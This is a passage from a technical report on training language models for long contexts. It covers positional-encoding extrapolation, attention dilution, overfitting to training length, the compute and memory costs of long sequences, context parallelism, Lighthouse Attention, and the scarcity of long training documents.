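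A developer can also cover the new distances in training without using long sequences. *PoSE* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cuts several short chunks from a long text, joins them in one window of ordinary length, and skips ahead in the position numbers between chunks. A window of 8,192 tokens might have one half numbered from 0 and the other from 20,000. The skips and chunk lengths change with each example, so training eventually covers the whole target range. Zhou and colleagues' random position numbers for addition work similarly. However, each token in such a window still attends to at most 8,192 others, so the model isn't trained to find one relevant token among 100,000.

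### Removing the position encoding

Even if the position encoding produces the unfamiliar values, removing it doesn't solve the problem, because a decoder-only Transformer can work out positions without it.

In the construction by Kazemnejad and colleagues described earlier, one attention head outputs 1/*t* at position *t*. The next part of the layer, a small feed-forward network, converts this to *t*. Their second theorem shows that later layers can turn these positions into distances. If the query at position *t* contains the numbers (1, −*t*) and the key at position *i* contains (*i*, 1), their product is

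$$1\cdot i+(-t)\cdot 1=-(t-i).$$

The rest of the query and key can still represent content, so the attention score is the sum of a content term and a distance term, as in T5's encoding. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Kazemnejad and colleagues therefore compared the attention weights of trained models and found that NoPE's were most similar to those of models using T5's encoding and least similar to those of models using RoPE and absolute positions.

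Positions that a model calculates in this way can also fall outside the trained range. For every *t* beyond the training length, the output 1/*t* is a new value that the feed-forward network was not trained to convert. Neighboring positions also become harder to tell apart, because the outputs for positions 100 and 101 differ by about 0.0001, while those for 10,000 and 10,001 differ by a ten-thousandth of that. NoPE's performance, measured by perplexity, did collapse soon after 1.4 times the training length, as the earlier table showed.

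*Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) describes the same problem in larger language models without position encoding. These models form their own position vectors inside their layers. Beyond the context window, the vectors take on unfamiliar values and the distribution of attention collapses. One proposed remedy, adapted from position interpolation, interpolates between the vectors from within the window to cover the longer text, enlarges them slightly, and replaces the model's own vectors with the result. This requires no further training, and doing it at a single early layer is enough because the position information passes from there to the later layers.

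Accuracy can fall even when every position is familiar, as the September 2026 copying experiments by Nevermann and Gros show. Their models trained on delays of 15 to 25 tokens between a string and its copy, in windows of 256, and were then tested on delays of up to 120. RoPE did worst and NoPE best. RoPE met no untrained angles, because in every training window it had rotated tokens at all distances up to 255. But the tokens to be copied now lay 60 or 100 positions back instead of 20, and the models had learned which tokens to attend to from examples where the distance was always about the same. Dividing positions by a constant can't correct this, since every position was already in range.

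When Nevermann and Gros widened the range of training delays from 0–5 to 0–50 tokens, the models handled longer delays, but the longest delay they could handle shrank as a proportion of the trained range. Zhou and colleagues had found the opposite with addition, where the length models could handle grew faster than the training length. Nevermann and Gros report the best of five runs for each encoding, though the runs differed little. NoPE also needed a fairly large model. Smaller NoPE models struggled even with delays they had trained on, while RoPE and ALiBi remained much more stable at those sizes.

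### Attention spread over more tokens

Even a model with a perfect position encoding has to find the relevant tokens among more irrelevant ones. The softmax weights always add up to 1, and every visible token gets a share. Suppose one relevant token scores 10 points higher than all the others, which have equal scores. Among *n* tokens its weight is

$$\alpha=\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+n-1}.$$

With 8,192 tokens, the relevant token gets a weight of 0.73 and dominates the average. With 131,072 tokens it gets 0.14, and with a million only 0.02, so the head's output consists almost entirely of irrelevant material. The relevant token's score is still 10 higher than the others. That lead was large enough for the lengths in training, and nothing in the training data pushed the model to make it larger.

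To keep the same weight, the lead has to grow with the logarithm of the length. Going from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens multiplies the number of competing tokens by 16, and ln 16 is 2.8, so the lead must rise from 10 to 12.8. Multiplying all scores by a factor that grows with the length can do this. With a factor of ln *n* divided by ln 8,192, which is 1.31 at 131,072 tokens, the lead becomes 13.1 and the weight recovers to 0.78. According to Vasylenko and colleagues, David Chiang and Peter Cholak showed in 2022 that this dilution breaks extrapolation and proposed such a logarithmic factor. Others have since argued that dilution is a basic property of softmax, and some have proposed replacing softmax.

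Unlike in the example, irrelevant tokens in real text don't all get the same score. A longer text also contains more passages that resemble the one the model needs, and multiplying all scores by the same factor increases the weight of those passages too, relative to lower-scoring tokens.

YaRN uses a version of this remedy. To extend the context by a factor of *s*, it sharpens attention by multiplying the scores by (0.1 ln *s* + 1)², which is 1.30 for a factor of 4 and 1.63 for a factor of 16. Peng and colleagues found the formula by trying different values on LLaMA models and keeping those with the lowest perplexity. The formula probably corrects more than dilution. In a test on 896 documents of 16,000 tokens, about the same value was best for the beginning of a document as for its end. At the beginning there are no more tokens to attend to than in training, so sharper attention must help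 there for another reason, perhaps because it offsets some of the blurring from stretched positions.

Sliding-window attention limits how many tokens compete for attention. Each token attends only to the most recent ones, for example the last 4,096. In the example above, the relevant token then has a weight of 0.84 however long the text becomes, provided it lies inside the window. The distance between a token and those it attends to never exceeds the window either, so RoPE stays within its trained range. However, a token can't attend directly to anything before the window. Information from further back can still reach it through several layers, each moving the information forward by up to one window, but every intermediate token has to preserve it.

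In practice, developers often keep some layers that attend to the whole text. Vasylenko and colleagues tried this on a SmolLM3 checkpoint trained only on 4,096-token sequences. SmolLM3 uses RoPE in some layers and no position encoding in others. They gave the RoPE layers a sliding window of 4,096 tokens and let the other layers keep attending to the whole text. The model found every hidden fact in texts of 4,096 tokens and none in texts of 8,192. Limiting distance and competition in most layers was not enough to preserve accuracy beyond the training length.

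### Methods that are correct only on short inputs

A model can also fail because it solved the training problems in a way that doesn't extend to longer ones. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, gave an early theoretical account of why this is so common. They studied tasks in which a system updates its state as it reads each symbol. In parity, the simplest example, the state is either "even" or "odd" and switches at every 1.

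The obvious method is to compute the states one by one. A Transformer that does this in a single pass needs about one layer per symbol, because each step depends on the result of the last. Real models have far fewer layers than tokens, so they have to use another method. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the input length. A shortcut gives the right answer on every possible input of the length it was built for, not only on the training examples.

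A single transformer layer can compute parity. Attention computes the average of the bits so far, which gives their sum, and the feed-forward network computes whether the sum is odd. For 1 1 0 1, the average over four bits is 0.75, so the sum is 3, which is odd. The last step is the weak point because the feed-forward network has to represent a function that alternates with every additional 1, and it needs more units the further the function extends. If the training strings never contain more than 20 ones, the network isn't trained to keep alternating at 21. This fits Anil and colleagues' fixed-length parity test, where models failed on counts of ones that were absent from training.

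Other shortcuts fail on long inputs because the network has too few layers rather than too few units. Liu and colleagues prove that a Transformer can handle any such task by combining steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 steps and eleven for 2,000, so if each round uses one layer, a ten-layer network that has learned this method can't handle 2,000 steps. Many tasks also have shortcuts with a fixed number of layers, but tracking five cups as someone shuffles them probably doesn't. No network with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width can do it in one pass for inputs of every length, unless two classes of problems that researchers believe to be different turn out to be the same.

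In Liu and colleagues' experiments, shallow Transformers trained in the ordinary way learned shortcuts on a wide variety of these tasks and then did poorly at unseen lengths. To address this, they trained the model to write down the state after every symbol and biased its attention toward recent tokens. Each step then needs only the last state and the next symbol, so the number of layers no longer limits the number of steps. The attention bias may matter as much as writing down the states, since Anil and colleagues' fine-tuned models also wrote out their steps and still failed on longer strings.

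The theory describes which solutions a network can represent, but not why training settles on a particular one or when it would find a method that works at any length. Language models can also learn cruder length-dependent habits, such as ending an answer after a familiar number of tokens, which is mainly a problem in instruction tuning.

### Overfitting to the training length

The most recent explanation concerns how long a model trains. Vasylenko and colleagues found that extrapolation peaks and then declines as training continues, which they compare to ordinary overfitting. The design of their experiment makes the other explanations less likely.

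They trained the models on 40 billion tokens of web text. They replaced RoPE with a combination of NoPE and ALiBi that was already known to extrapolate well, and used no attention scaling. The encoding and the attention formula stayed the same throughout training, so neither can explain why a model did well on long sequences after 20,000 steps and badly after 80,000. The five groups differed only in regularization, the techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. One had weight decay, one had no regularization, and three had different forms of dropout. Each group had three runs. The curves showing the peak and decline come from the best run in each group, but the final averages over all three runs rank the groups the same way. The models with weight decay collapsed almost immediately at twice the training length, and those with properly placed dropout lasted longest.

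The finding that weight decay makes things worse doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' suggestion that keeping the products of queries and keys small might prevent RoPE's runaway scores. Weight decay keeps a model's weights small, which is different from keeping those products small, and these models didn't use RoPE. Vasylenko and colleagues don't identify what changes inside a model as it specializes, so overfitting to length describes the pattern more than it explains the mechanism.

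Dropout works only in the right place because of normalization, a step that divides a vector by its typical size. Dropout sets a random fraction *p* of the values to zero and enlarges the others by 1/(1 − *p*), so the average stays the same. The typical size, which depends on the squares of the values, goes up. If dropout comes before normalization, as is usual, the model divides by a larger number in training than in use, and the average signal reaching the next step shrinks by the factor

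$$\left(1+\frac{p}{1-p}\,\kappa\right)^{-1/2},$$

where κ compares the size of the part that dropout affects with the size of the whole. With *p* = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, the signal is about 9% weaker in training than in use. Moving dropout after normalization removes this difference. It still makes the values more variable than they are in use, and Vasylenko and colleagues' own variant, called VPAD, corrects most of that as well.

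They then tested the idea on SmolLM3 with the sliding windows described above. They trained it on another billion tokens, still in sequences of 4,096, so any improvement on longer texts had to come from extrapolation. The table shows, for a dropout rate of 0.3, the percentage of hidden facts the model found and its score on the whole RULER suite.

| Additional training | Needle, 8,000 tokens | Needle, 256,000 tokens | RULER, 4,000 tokens | RULER, 8,000 tokens | RULER, 32,000 tokens |
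|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 83.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| With weight decay | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Dropout before normalization | 82.2 | 0 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalization | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| VPAD | 100 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 54.3 | 27.4 |

In the needle test, only dropout placed after normalization took the model from failing at twice its training length to succeeding at 64 times that length. The result also depended heavily on the dropout rate. With this placement and a rate of 0.1, the model found three quarters of the facts at 16,000 tokens but none at 256,000.

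Gains were much smaller on the broader benchmarks. On RULER, which includes tasks that require more than finding one fact, the score fell by about a third at twice the training length and by two thirds at eight times. The model also lost 6 to 9 points at its training length. On HELMET, whose tasks are more realistic, the version with dropout after normalization scored 39 at 8,000 tokens and 29 at 32,000 when answering from retrieved passages, while the version with weight decay scored close to zero. On questions about long documents, it scored between 15 and 18, compared with 6 or 7 for weight decay. Both are clear improvements, but the model was still poor at these tasks. Average accuracy on ordinary short benchmarks dropped from 68.8% to 65.7%, or to 67.2% with VPAD.

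Some of the ability to extrapolate already seems to be present after pretraining. Averaging the weights of ten checkpoints from SmolLM3's original pretraining, with no further training, let the sliding-window version find 41% of hidden facts at 8,000 tokens. Dropout also helped Mamba2, a language model that uses a fixed-size memory instead of attention, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to Transformers.

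Vasylenko and colleagues also tested whether dropout makes length-dependent scaling of attention unnecessary. They trained sliding-window versions of SmolLM3 on sequences of 8,192 tokens, with and without this scaling, and measured how well the models learned a task from examples in the prompt. They compared these models with the finished SmolLM3, with and without YaRN. The finished model's training had continued on sequences of up to 64,000 tokens.

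| Prompt length (tokens) | Finished SmolLM3 | Finished SmolLM3 with YaRN | VPAD | VPAD with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 54.5 | 48.1 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 64,000 | 78.2 | 76.9 | 66.1 | 72.8 |
| 128,000 | 4.6 | 83.3 | 66.1 | 74.1 |
| 256,000 | 0.0 | 77.2 | 68.4 | 76.6 |
| 512,000 | 0.0 | 57.4 | 68.0 | 76.2 |

Adding scaling to dropout raised the score by about 8 points at the longest lengths, so the two appear to fix different problems. RoPE failed in the finished model, whose score fell from 78 to 5 as soon as the prompt exceeded its training length. YaRN raised that limit but didn't remove it, and its score declined beyond 128,000 tokens.

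A steady score on this task is weak evidence that a model uses the whole prompt, because the most recent examples may be enough to learn the task. The version with scaling did improve as the prompt grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, which suggests that it used some of the earlier examples too. The finished model with YaRN still matched or beat that version on prompts of 64,000 to 256,000 tokens, but it had also trained on about 100 billion tokens beyond the shared starting point, compared with 1.5 billion for the versions with dropout.

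## What does it cost to train on longer sequences?

If a developer trains on the same number of tokens but in longer sequences, the computation for attention grows in proportion to sequence length, while all other computation stays the same. For a model with 8 billion parameters, attention takes more computation than everything else combined once sequences exceed about 30,000 tokens. By the usual estimate, training on million-token sequences takes about 28 times as much computation per token as training on 8,000-token sequences. Memory use also grows with length, and beyond a certain length one sequence no longer fits on one GPU. Developers can reduce the computation and memory needed, but many of the methods give the model less practice at relating distant tokens.

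### Why attention comes to dominate

In the forward pass, a Transformer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with *N* parameters needs about 2*N* operations per token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many. Training therefore takes about 6*N* operations per token, whatever the sequence length.

Attention adds to this. In each layer, a token's query meets the keys of up to *T* tokens, where *T* is the sequence length. The vectors of all the heads together are usually about as long as the model's width *w*, so each meeting takes about 2*w* operations. Averaging the *T* values takes another 2*w* each. This makes 4*wT* operations in the forward pass and 12*wT* with the backward pass included. For a model with ℓ layers, the cost per token is

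$$C(T)=6N+12\,\ell\,w\,T .$$

*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to report the speed of a system that trains large models on a single GPU.

Attention computation per sequence grows with the square of the sequence's length. With a fixed number of training tokens, doubling the length halves the number of sequences, so total attention computation doubles instead of quadrupling.

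The table applies the formula to a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the same dimensions as Meta's Llama 3 8B. Here and below, 8K means 8,192 tokens, 128K means 131,072 and 1M means 1,048,576.

| Sequence length | Operations per token (billions) | Share of attention | Cost relative to 8K | Same, with causal masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 61 | 21% | 1 | 1 |
| 32K | 100 | 52% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
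| 128K | 254 | 81% | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 1M | 1,697 | 97% | 27.9 | 16.0 |

Attention takes as much compute as the rest of the network when *T* = *N*/(2ℓ*w*), which is 30,500 tokens for this model. The number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width, so wider models reach this point at longer lengths. A smaller model with 530 million parameters, 30 layers and a width of 1,024 reaches it at about 8,600 tokens.

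The formula counts *T* keys for every token, but the causal mask limits the average token to about half the sequence. The last column gives figures for software that skips the masked half, which halves the attention compute. The crossover then moves to about 61,000 tokens, and compute per token at 1M falls from 28 times the 8K figure to 16 times.

Both conventions are in use. Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) note in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* that two common training frameworks count the operations of causal attention differently, so they compare the frameworks by tokens per second. For long sequences, the operation counts reported for the same training run could differ by almost a factor of two. GPU-hours and tokens per second don't depend on how operations are counted.

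Measured speeds for Llama 3 8B fit the causal version better. In *Untied Ulysses*, Ghadia, Abraham and colleagues (2026) trained the model on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, using a standard method to split each sequence between them. Each GPU processed 2,320 tokens per second at 128K and 475 at 1M, which is 4.9 times slower. The formula predicts a slowdown of 6.7 times without causal masking and 5.8 with it. The measured slowdown is probably smaller than both because communication and data transfers take time at every length. From 1M to 2M, where attention dominates, speed fell by a factor of 1.93, close to the 1.95 that the causal version predicts. At these speeds, a billion training tokens take about 120 GPU-hours at 128K and 580 at 1M.

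### NVIDIA's measurements up to a million tokens

Fan and colleagues at NVIDIA tested the same relationship on a much larger model, which has 2 trillion parameters and uses about 130 billion of them for each token. They timed benchmark training steps, not a full training run, on 512 GPUs with sequences from 8K to 1M tokens. Every step contained 4 million tokens, so steps with longer sequences had fewer of them.

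| Sequence length | Sequences per step | GPUs sharing one sequence | Seconds per step | Memory per GPU (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 512 | 1 | 5.1 | 272 |
| 64K | 64 | 8 | 7.0 | 280 |
| 256K | 16 | 32 | 12.4 | 290 |
| 1M | 4 | 128 | 35.8 | 283 |

A training step took seven times as long with 1M-token sequences as with 8K-token sequences. If the GPUs kept up these speeds, training on a trillion tokens would take about 173,000 GPU-hours at 8K and 1.2 million at 1M.

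The breakdown of GPU time supports the derivation. Between 64K and 1M, a sixteenfold increase in length, softmax attention time grew by a factor of 15.3. Time spent on the large matrix multiplications in the rest of the network varied by less than 5% over the whole range. Softmax attention rose from 3% of GPU activity at 8K to 64% at 1M.

The increase is much smaller than the 28 times in the worked example, for two reasons. The model uses 16 times as many parameters per token, so attention starts as a much smaller part of the total. It also replaces softmax attention in some of its layers with linear attention, which condenses all earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory, so its compute per token doesn't depend on length. Peng, Ghosh and Quesnelle (2026) note in *Long Context Pre-Training with Lighthouse Attention* that this fixed-size memory limits what the model can recall from far back.

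More arithmetic explains only part of the slowdown. By NVIDIA's count, the number of operations per step grew about 4.9 times from 8K to 1M, while each GPU performed 30% fewer operations per second. The GPUs slowed partly because the model's matrix multiplications ran in a fast 8-bit format and its softmax attention in a slower 16-bit one, so as attention grew, a larger share of the work ran at the slower speed. They also slowed because GPUs sharing a sequence have to exchange data.

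### Memory

Longer sequences also need more memory, which can make training impossible, not just slow. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Out of the Memory Barrier* that memory, rather than time, is the main obstacle to long-context training, because a model may need only a modest amount of such training. They say the practical limit for training on a single GPU is often 32,000 tokens.

Most of this memory goes to activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass. The backward pass needs them to calculate the adjustments, so the GPU has to keep them or compute them again. Each token produces its own activations, so the memory they take up grows in proportion to sequence length. Activation checkpointing, a common remedy, keeps only the input to each layer and recomputes the rest during the backward pass.

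Ghadia and colleagues give formulas for the memory that each stage needs. The table shows the results for a single sequence in the 8-billion-parameter example, with checkpointing. An H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory.

| What takes up memory | 128K tokens | 1M tokens | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored inputs to all 32 layers | 34 GB | 275 GB | move them to the computer's main memory |
| Attention in one layer | 9 GB | 69 GB | split the sequence across GPUs |
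| Feed-forward network in one layer | 13 GB | 107 GB | process the tokens in pieces |
| Predictions over the whole vocabulary | 129 GB | 1,031 GB | process the tokens in pieces |

The last row is so large because the model scores each of the more than 100,000 entries in its vocabulary for every token in the sequence. The software can easily avoid this by calculating the scores for a few thousand tokens at a time and then discarding them. Attention is harder to divide up because the result for each token depends on all the earlier ones.

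Each remedy slows training somewhat. Recomputing activations means running most of the forward pass twice. Attention takes up most of the time at 512K tokens, and Ghadia and colleagues found that training at that length ran 23% faster when they also stored the results of attention instead of recomputing them. This used only half a gigabyte more memory per GPU.

Older attention code calculated the score for every pair of tokens and wrote the complete table to memory before averaging. The table grows with the square of the sequence length. At 128K tokens it has 17 billion entries, which take 34 GB for a single head at two bytes per entry. Newer code, beginning with FlashAttention, computes the table in small blocks and keeps only the averages. Attention still takes quadratic time, but its memory now grows only in proportion to length.

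Memory use can again grow with the square of sequence length because of the mask, the part of the input that determines which tokens may attend to which. *Long-Context Attention Benchmark* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven attention programs. Two of them, including PyTorch's standard function, built a full two-dimensional mask with an entry for every pair of tokens. This let them handle any attention pattern, but they used too much memory to be practical for long sequences.

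Li and colleagues reduce activation memory in another way. They process the sequence in chunks, discarding each chunk's activations and recomputing them for the backward pass, so activation memory depends on the chunk size instead of the sequence length. The keys and values of all earlier chunks still accumulate because later tokens attend to them, and for one typical model design they take up 64 GB at 256K tokens. Li and colleagues move these to main memory and fetch them just before each layer uses them. With this method, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 on sequences of 4 million tokens with one GPU, and memory use rose by about 10 MB for every 10,000 additional tokens.

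But the method is slow, because the GPU works through the chunks one after another, and with full attention it still has to do all the quadratic work. The method suits a small team fine-tuning a model on a few long documents better than a company training on hundreds of billions of tokens.

### Splitting one sequence across GPUs

Large developers usually use context parallelism, which splits a sequence into slices and gives each GPU one slice along with its activations. Most of the network processes each token separately, so the GPUs can do this work without exchanging data. Attention does require them to exchange data, because a token near the end may need keys and values from every slice.

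In ring attention, each GPU keeps its own queries and passes keys and values on to the next GPU. After as many rounds as there are GPUs, each GPU has compared its queries with every key. The alternative, all-to-all exchange, redistributes the data so that each GPU holds the whole sequence for a few heads. With 32 heads and eight GPUs, each GPU computes ordinary attention for four heads, then sends the results back to the GPUs that hold the corresponding slices. This takes only one exchange before attention and one after, but a model can't use more GPUs this way than it has heads.

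On eight GPUs, Ghadia and colleagues found all-to-all exchange 12% faster than ring attention at 128K tokens and 4% faster at 1M, where attention arithmetic takes up most of the time. Software quality made a bigger difference, with PyTorch's own ring attention running at about half the speed of all-to-all exchange at 1M tokens.

Causal masking makes the work uneven when a sequence is split equally by length among GPUs. The GPU with the first slice has few earlier tokens to attend to, while the one with the last slice has the whole sequence, so some GPUs are left waiting. A common solution is to give each GPU one piece from the beginning and one from the end. With four GPUs and eight pieces, the first GPU takes pieces 1 and 8, the second takes 2 and 7, and so on, so all four have the same amount of work.

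The all-to-all exchange also needs temporary storage as large as the queries, keys and values. Ghadia and colleagues reduce this by processing a few heads at a time and reusing the storage. Their method fit a sequence of 5 million tokens on eight H100s, compared with 4 million for the previous best. At that length, each GPU processed only 98 tokens per second, so a training step on one sequence would take nearly two hours.

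Context parallelism keeps memory per GPU constant if the number of GPUs grows with the sequence. In NVIDIA's test, every GPU handled 8K tokens at every sequence length, and memory use stayed between 272 and 290 GB. But communication for splitting sequences took 12.5 times as long in total at 1M tokens as at 64K, and at 1M nearly all of it happened while the GPU was doing no computation. The GPUs came in groups of 72 with fast links, and the links between groups were about nine times slower. At 256K, the 32 GPUs sharing a sequence fit in one group, but at 1M the 128 GPUs had to span two.

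Bu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about slow links in tests on 8 to 96 GPUs. The best methods used all-to-all exchange among the eight GPUs in each server and ring attention between servers, which reduces the data sent over the slower links.

Training on longer sequences can also reduce the variety of text in each model update. NVIDIA's training step covered 512 sequences at 8K tokens but only four at 1M. To keep the same variety, a developer has to process more tokens per update.

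### Cheaper attention, and what it gives up

The methods above make long sequences fit, but they don't change the number of attention operations. To reduce that number, a developer has to make each token attend to fewer others.

When a long training sequence consists of many short, unrelated documents, masking attention between them reduces computation without losing anything useful. If a sequence of 131,072 tokens holds 64 documents of 2,048 tokens each, the mask cuts attention work by a factor of 64. But the model never trains on distances beyond 2,048 tokens, so by this report's definition its training length is 2,048, whatever the length of the packed sequence. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's statement that a model trained on 128K sequences unless they also know how long the documents were.

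Sliding windows, described earlier as a way to limit competition for attention, also save work. In a layer with a 4,096-token window, attention work per token stops growing once the sequence is longer than the window. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a 314-billion-parameter model that has three sliding-window layers for each full-attention layer and was trained on sequences of up to 256K tokens. If the 8-billion-parameter model in the example used this ratio with a window of 4,096, its attention work at 128K tokens would fall to 27% of the original and its total work to 41%. With this ratio, attention work can't fall below a quarter of the original at any sequence length, because a quarter of the layers still use full attention.

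Windows also reduce communication, because in a windowed layer a GPU needs only the last part of the preceding slice. But they cut off direct access to earlier text and have other side effects, which the next section describes.

Sparse attention lets a token attend to distant text, but only to selected parts of it. Li and colleagues divide the earlier text into pages of 128 tokens and average the keys on each page. They compare the current queries with these averages and compute attention only for the best-matching pages. This made training about 3.7 times faster at 64K tokens and up to 13.5 times faster at 256K. However, one important token among 127 irrelevant ones may barely change its page's average, so the model may never attend to it. DeepSeek's V4 model also switched to sparse attention, as the next section explains.

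Sparse attention also needs special software, and in late 2025 little of it was suitable for training language models. Bu and colleagues examined five programs for block-sparse attention. Two could not do the backward pass, and two others did not support grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 and many other models use to save memory by having several query heads share one set of keys and values. The fifth supported both but ran out of memory in their tests.

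These savings matter most when a developer trains on long sequences for much of the run. This is especially true of reinforcement learning on long reasoning, where the model also has to generate the sequences. A later section covers that case.

### Lighthouse Attention

Lighthouse Attention, which Peng and colleagues at Nous Research published in May 2026, uses an approximation that takes less compute for most of pretraining and returns to full attention at the end. The method picks out a shorter sequence and runs ordinary attention on it, so it doesn't need special software for sparse attention.

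In each layer, Lighthouse represents the text at several levels of detail. With three levels and a pooling factor of 4, the first level contains the original tokens, the second averages of 4 neighboring tokens, and the third averages of 16. Lighthouse averages queries as well as keys and values. Most earlier hierarchical methods compress only the keys and values, so they still have one query for every token.

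Lighthouse next chooses which entries to keep. It keeps the entire coarsest level, so every part of the text has at least a rough representation, then adds the highest-scoring entries from the finer levels. In the simplest version, an entry's score is the length of its query or key vector, and a summary's score is the highest score among the tokens it covers. This takes very little compute, but it doesn't check whether a particular query matches a particular key. Another version does, but takes more compute.

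If *n* is the original length, *p* the pooling factor, *m* the number of levels and *k* the selection budget, the shortened sequence has at most

$$S=\frac{n}{p^{\,m-1}}+(m-1)\,p\,k$$

entries. For a sequence of 98,304 tokens with *p* = 4, *m* = 3 and *k* = 1,536, this gives 6,144 + 12,288 = 18,432 entries. The sequence is 5.3 times shorter, so attention on it takes 28 times less work.

Finally, Lighthouse copies each result back to token positions. A summary of tokens 0 to 3 contains information about token 3, which the causal mask must hide from earlier tokens, so Lighthouse writes that summary's result to positions 3 to 6, starting at the last token the summary covers.

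A model trained this way can't use Lighthouse to generate text, because averaging queries requires having them all at once, and during generation they arrive one at a time. Peng and colleagues therefore switch to full attention for the last part of training. They mainly wanted to know whether a model that had spent most of its training on summaries could still learn to use full attention properly.

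The test used a 530-million-parameter model on sequences of 98,304 tokens. Every run lasted 16,000 steps and covered about 50 billion tokens. The baseline used full attention throughout. The Lighthouse runs used the approximation in 26 of the 30 layers for 10,000 to 12,000 steps, then switched to full attention for the remaining steps. At the switch, the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, jumped to between 1.1 and 1.6. It recovered within 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell below the baseline's.

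| | Full attention throughout | Lighthouse, then full attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 303 | 180–228 |
| Tokens per second per GPU in the first stage | 46,000 | 75,000–126,000 |
| Final training loss | 0.724 | 0.68–0.71 |
| Hidden digits found | 72% | 65–76% |

The method saved between 25% and 41% of the GPU time. It could not have saved much more with this schedule, because the final stage uses full attention and takes as long per step as the baseline. The 6,000 steps in that stage took about 114 of the 180 GPU-hours in the fastest run. A shorter final stage would save more time, but among the runs that varied its length, those with longer final stages ended with lower loss.

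Larger models would probably save less at the same length, because attention accounts for a smaller share of their work. By the formula above, attention at 98,304 tokens takes 11 times as much work as the rest of the network in this small model, but only about 3 times as much in the 8-billion-parameter example. Longer sequences would increase the savings. In a test of a single attention layer at 512K tokens, Lighthouse was 17 times faster than full attention for the forward and backward passes together.

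The evidence on quality is weaker. The approximation had a lower loss than the baseline, which is surprising, and Peng and colleagues suggest that selecting fewer entries may act as regularization. But loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so, like perplexity, it is weak evidence that a model uses distant information.

The hidden-digit test is more direct. Peng and colleagues hid a single digit in random letters and numbers and asked the model for it, because a model this small almost always failed the usual needle test. Three of the four Lighthouse models matched or beat the baseline, and the fourth found 65% of the digits against the baseline's 72%. Loss predicted the results poorly. With the scoring method that needs more compute, raising the budget from 1,536 to 2,048 entries slightly worsened the loss, from 0.688 to 0.697, but raised the share of digits found from 73% to 76%. The differences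 are small, and the task is even easier than the usual needle test.

The sequences also held less text than their token counts suggest. The model read text one byte at a time, so 98,304 tokens of English are about 98,000 characters, or roughly 25,000 ordinary tokens. The experiments support Lighthouse as a more efficient way to raise the training length of a small model. But no test went beyond the training length, so the experiments provide no evidence about whether the resulting model extrapolates better or worse than one trained with full attention throughout.

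## How do developers divide training between short and long sequences?

Developers use sequences of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens for most of a model's training because long documents are scarce and short sequences take less computation per token. In controlled tests, models trained on short sequences also did better on standard benchmarks. Near the end of training, developers switch to much longer sequences, a stage called context extension. This stage can raise the training length to 128K or 256K tokens, sometimes with only 1% or 2% of the training tokens. How well it works depends partly on design choices that developers must make before pretraining.

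### Few documents are long

Most web documents are short. When Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) packed web text into 8,192-token sequences and masked attention between documents, fewer than 1% of the separate pieces of text filled a whole sequence. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that long training texts typically come from books, wikis and academic papers.

Because long documents cluster in a few fields, a developer who selects for length also changes the subject matter. Zhu and colleagues tested an earlier method that sorts text by length and trains on the short pieces first. Models with 1 billion parameters averaged 53.9% on standard benchmarks after one pass from short to long, 54.3% after the same training without sorting, and 54.5% after cycling through the lengths eight times. The researchers attribute the single pass's lower score to the shift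 in subject matter, though the differences are under one percentage point.

Even data collected for context extension contains many short documents. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes the long-context data for Trinity Large, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. Its developers sampled their pretraining text with a probability that rose with document length, from 1% to 90% for documents of 128K tokens, and added scanned PDFs, textbooks, scientific papers and whole code repositories joined into single documents. The resulting 117 billion tokens come from 35.6 million documents, an average of about 3,300 tokens each. Long documents still make up a larger share of the tokens than of the documents, since one with 128K tokens contains about as many tokens as forty average ones.

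Developers pack short documents together to fill long sequences. A mask between the documents keeps the model from training on distances longer than a single document. Without the mask, each token can also attend to earlier documents, but randomly chosen documents rarely help predict the next token, so the model mostly learns to ignore distant text.

Some developers therefore make their own long-range exercises. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, ran short of long material while extending Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from Swiss universities that read text, images and audio. Naturally long documents supplied 79% of the image data they wanted at 32K tokens, 47% at 64K and 34% at 128K, and short documents made up the rest. They also built exercises around long texts, in which the model has to report how often certain words occur,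 restore the original order of a document's shuffled sections, or find a fact hidden among similar distractors.

These exercises made up 22% to 25% of the tokens that Xu and colleagues added for long contexts, but the model learns only from the answers, which are a few tokens long. They estimate that answers are about 0.05% of the exercise tokens at 256K. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that is roughly 2.4 million tokens out of nearly 5 billion.

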